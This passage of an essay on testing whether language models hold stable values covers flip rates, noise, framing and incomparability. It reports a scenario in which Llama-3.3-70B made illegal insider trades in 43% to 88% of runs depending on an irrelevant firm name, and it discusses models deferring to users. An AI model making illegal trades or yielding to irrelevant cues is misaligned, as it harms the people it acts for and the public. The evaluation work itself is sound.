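
| Action | Heads | Tails |
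|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

X seems the better choice because it guarantees an improved version of one outcome, while Y gives the same chances of the ordinary versions. But the person has no preference between A+ and B if the coin lands heads, or between B+ and A if it lands tails, so it is hard to explain why X is better.

Hare favours taking the improvement. One argument for this is that X has the higher average value however the missing preferences are consistently filled in. For any values u that complete the person's preferences, X is worth (u(A+) + u(B+))/2 on average and Y is worth (u(A) + u(B))/2. X is worth more because the person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B.

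### Testing a model with small improvements

A tester could apply this pattern to a model that splits evenly between A and B. If the options are tied, a slight improvement to either one should make the model favour it. If they can't be ranked, only a large improvement should have a reliable effect. The model should still choose A+ over A, and X over Y, nearly every time, which a model choosing at random would not do.

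Noise makes the result harder to interpret because comparisons between similar options are often more reliable than comparisons between unlike ones. In the noisy-utility model from the research on coherence, an improvement of 0.2 wins 98% of comparisons if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 58% if it has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that values A and B equally could therefore choose A+ over A 98% of the time and A+ over B only 58% of the time, which is easy to mistake for the pattern of options that can't be ranked. Telling 58% from 50% reliably takes about 300 independent runs. Testing several sizes of improvement would help, because if A and B are tied, even the smallest improvement should make the agent choose A+ over B more often.

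Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are close to such a test. Options that can't be ranked could explain a flat stretch on a ladder, but not why a model would choose a better version less often than a worse one.

Switching between two options can do harm even if they can't be ranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common view is that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. If careers in music and law can't be ranked, this view permits either. But someone who switches from music to law, and then to a musical career slightly worse than the first, may find each step permissible and still end up worse off than at the start. Broome answers that choosing one career commits a person to it unless they disown the earlier choice. Chang argues that people can create a reason to stay with an option by committing to it.

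A model that starts each run without a record of its earlier answers can't commit to a decision across runs. If it recommends intensive care on Monday, comfort care on Tuesday and intensive care on Wednesday, the patient may suffer the burdens of both without the full benefit of either. A hospital can prevent this by putting the first decision and its reasons in the patient's record, so that the model reopens the question only when something has changed.

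### Telling the explanations apart

Five tests help distinguish the explanations. The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce if it were the only cause and the model's reports of its state were accurate.

| Explanation | Are flips confined to close cases? | Do irrelevant details move the choice? | Do relevant reasons move it the right way? | Does yielding depend on how firmly the model held its answer? | Does the model report doubt? |
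|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about facts | Yes | Only in close cases | Yes, especially new evidence | Yes | Yes, about the facts |
| Uncertainty about what is right | Yes | Only in close cases | Yes, especially moral arguments | Yes | Yes, about what matters most |
| Tie | Yes | Yes, with little harm | Yes, even slight ones | Yes, and it yields easily here | It calls the options equal |
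| Options that cannot be ranked | Yes, between unlike options | Yes, and switching can do harm | Only if they are strong | Yes, and it yields easily here | It calls neither option better |
| Ambiguous instruction | No | Only if they suggest a meaning | Yes, once the meaning is clear | Yes | It asks what the user meant |
| Wording that carries information | Mostly | No, because the details are relevant | Yes | Yes | It can name the cue |
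| Deference to the user | No | Yes, if they hint at the user's opinion | Less than the user's opinion does | No | Often not |
| No value at work | No | Yes, even in clear cases | No, or erratically | No | Its doubt doesn't track its flips |

Testers need to judge how close a case is without relying on whether the model changes its decision. If they call a case close because the model's decision changes, decisions will change in close cases by definition. A panel of people can rate closeness independently, although they may find different cases hard than the model does. Testers can also measure how strongly the model favors its preferred option in one set of runs and count reversals in another, but this shows only whether the model was undecided, not whether the case justified indecision.

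The fourth test adapts Yao and colleagues' comparison of firmly and loosely held answers. Most of the finished models they tested failed that comparison when the user named another answer. For a moral question, a tester could measure how firmly a model holds its answer by running the question many times before challenging it. The Bayesian standard for objections then applies as before.

A model's reported doubt is the weakest evidence in the table, because the model may have learned to write "this is a difficult case" before every answer, or to sound certain about everything. Its statements are informative only if it expresses more doubt about the cases where it reverses its decision than about the others.

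### The company name

Changing the trading firm's name raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of illegal trades from 43% to 88%. This result fits the last row of the table best, because the trade is clearly illegal and the firm's name is irrelevant to its legality. A tie or honest uncertainty would be a strange explanation for indecision in such a clear case. The model might have had conflicting goals of obeying the law and saving the firm, but the name would still be a bad basis for choosing between them.

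Nobody has published results for this effect from the other three tests, which would show whether the same model would trade more readily if the tip were public and the trade legal, whether its firmness affects how easily it yields, and whether it expresses more doubt under some names than others.

Models that always refused may also be sensitive to names, but their tendency to refuse may be so strong that the effect is too small to see. Raising the trading rate from 43% to 88% multiplies the odds of trading by about ten. For a model that trades in 0.1% of runs under one name, the same increase in odds would raise the rate only to about 1%, or three trades in 300 runs.

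### The clinical recommendations

The clinical recommendations seem to depend more on values. Paraphrasing had little effect on them, while reversing the values in a case changed many more. Chandak and colleagues also tested whether each model gave equal weight to the four principles of medical ethics, and rejected that hypothesis for 10 of the 12 models. This suggests that most models chose according to some systematic priorities.

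The test rejected equal weights for only 11 of the 25 physicians. Each physician answered each case once, while each model answered ten times, so the test had less data on the physicians. The result therefore doesn't mean the physicians had weaker values.

A flip rate counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether every changed recommendation moved towards the newly favoured option. The models' recommendations also varied no more on cases that divided the physicians than on other cases. This could be reasonable for a model with firm priorities, since physicians may disagree because their priorities differ, even if none of them is unsure. But a patient who hears the same confident recommendation every time can't tell from it that the question is contested.

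### The everyday disputes

The results on the disputes suggest a mixture of explanations. Verdicts flipped more often on disputes where the model already varied between runs, as we would expect if the model were uncertain. Different models also disagreed about these disputes. On average, two models gave the same verdict 70.8% of the time.

The reasoning traces support this interpretation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that three reasoning models rechecked their conclusions or considered another view of the dispute in 45.8% of traces. When one model did this, the others did it on the same dispute 85.2% of the time, so something about the dispute probably prompted it. Models' verdicts agreed across the three ways of asking 37.9% of the time when they rechecked under all three, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. A user who saw only the verdict would miss these signs of difficulty.

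Uncertainty doesn't explain all of the instability, because in 37.9% of the disputes (coincidentally the same figure), the verdict stayed the same through small edits but flipped when the point of view changed. These verdicts shifted away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one. Part of the cause could be that the wording carried information, since a neutral account may suggest that both sides had a case. The instruction could also have contributed, because the question changed along with the point of view.

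When the instructions were changed, verdicts switched from blaming the writer to clearing them 1,715 times and in the other direction 395 times. Deference to the person telling the story would produce this pattern, but random changes would also produce some of it, because the balanced sample began with unusually many verdicts against the writer.

### Whether such systems lack values altogether

Henselmans and Prinzhorn concluded from the insider trading results that people need systems that have values at all before they can discuss which values AI should follow. The organisation behind their work, the Aithos Foundation, separates moral competence (how consistently a system reasons about values) from moral confidence (how it handles uncertainty about facts and values when it acts). The test with company names measures consistency, and inconsistency is a weaker finding than the lack of values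 their conclusion implies.

Their conclusion follows only if an agent with values would be immune to irrelevant details. A weaker standard is more plausible. It requires a value to make a real difference to the choice but allows for other influences. The firm's name accounted for only about 15% of the variance in Llama's individual decisions across the four names. A value could therefore also have influenced the decisions, but this result doesn't show that one did, because most of the remaining variance was chance.

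A better test would vary both the name and whether the trade is legal. Suppose that making the merger public, and the trade therefore legal, raised the odds of trading fivefold under every name. The rate would go from 43% to 79% for Meridian Partners and from 88% to 97% for Phoenix Asset Management. The name would still bias the decision, but the law would also affect it under both names. If making the trade legal changed nothing, the claim that the law has no influence on the model would be much stronger.

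The claim is too broad in any case, because three of the seven models refused almost every time, and research on models' choices has found broad rankings that hold when the task changes. The results do support the narrower conclusion that any regard the four unstable models had for the law was too weak to control their decisions in this scenario.

### How often people waver

People also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinking habits. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, in a different order each time. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

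On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. People who weighed more features also tended to be less consistent.

The closest figure for models is the 3% of clinical recommendations that changed when Chandak and colleagues reran the original cases, since both studies compared each answer with the majority answer in its set. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, and because the people answered over days and could tire or reflect, while each model run started from the same state.

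Some human changes may be improvements. In the kidney interviews, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues also found that some people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. This might reflect clearer priorities or fatigue, and their choices alone aren't enough to tell which. Another group weighted the features very differently from one session to the next. Some of them may not yet have formed a view about how to allocate kidneys.

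*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a study in which 208 American judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. It also reports that when two underwriters at one insurance company priced the same risk, their premiums typically differed by 55%. These results are a baseline for disagreement between models, but they are little guide to how much one model should vary between runs, because each judge or underwriter might have given the same answer every time.

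### Framing in people

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

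The expected numbers of deaths are the same in both descriptions. Each student read only one, so the experiment didn't record anyone reversing a decision. But if the groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means at least half of such people would have chosen differently if they had read the other description.

These students still valued human life. They would surely have preferred a programme that saved 400 people to one that saved 200, whatever the wording. Their concern for life guided easy choices like that one, but wording could still influence the harder choice between certainty and risk. Similarly, someone who wavers between two kidney patients may care about both, and most people in that position would refuse to decide by surname.

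If wavering on hard cases doesn't show that a person lacks values, it doesn't show that a model lacks them either. But this doesn't excuse the company-name effect, because that case involved a clear crime and wasn't hard. Framing effects are mistakes in people too, so the comparison doesn't make them harmless in models. A mistake in one model can also affect all its users in the same way, whereas the mistakes of many separate advisers may partly cancel out.

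### Why a steady answer does not prove a value

A model can give the same answer every time because of a trained habit, such as always picking the first option on a list. Such a model will look stable if the tester never changes the order of the options.

Training can also make answers steadier without giving the model better reasons for them, as Yao and colleagues' results on factual questions suggest. The same could happen with moral and medical choices. Training might turn a model's weak and poorly founded preference for intensive care into a recommendation that never varies.

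A tester can check whether a model's consistent refusal reflects a value or a habit by varying the reason to refuse and the wording of the prompt separately. Suppose a model always refuses to trade on the tip about the merger. One new version keeps most of the wording, but the company has already announced the merger, so the trade is legal. In another, the tip is still secret, but nobody mentions "insider information" or says that management would object. A model that refuses because the trade is illegal should be willing to trade in the first version and refuse in the second. A model that has learned to refuse whenever a prompt looks like the published scenario may do the opposite.

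Unfamiliar cases make the test stronger. If a model respects confidential information, it should refuse to use a competitor's sealed bid that it finds while preparing an offer for a construction contract. Increasing what the model must give up by refusing would show how much weight it gives to confidentiality, since a preference it can follow without giving anything up may be very weak.

A model's response can express a value even though it came from training, since people's values also come from upbringing and practice. A trained response functions as a value if it still follows the relevant reason when the wording or situation changes and when doing so means giving up something that matters. At some point, distinguishing the two has no practical use. A strict rule can also express a value. Someone who never takes bribes needn't weigh each offer, but they must recognise a bribe when the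 other person calls it a gift.
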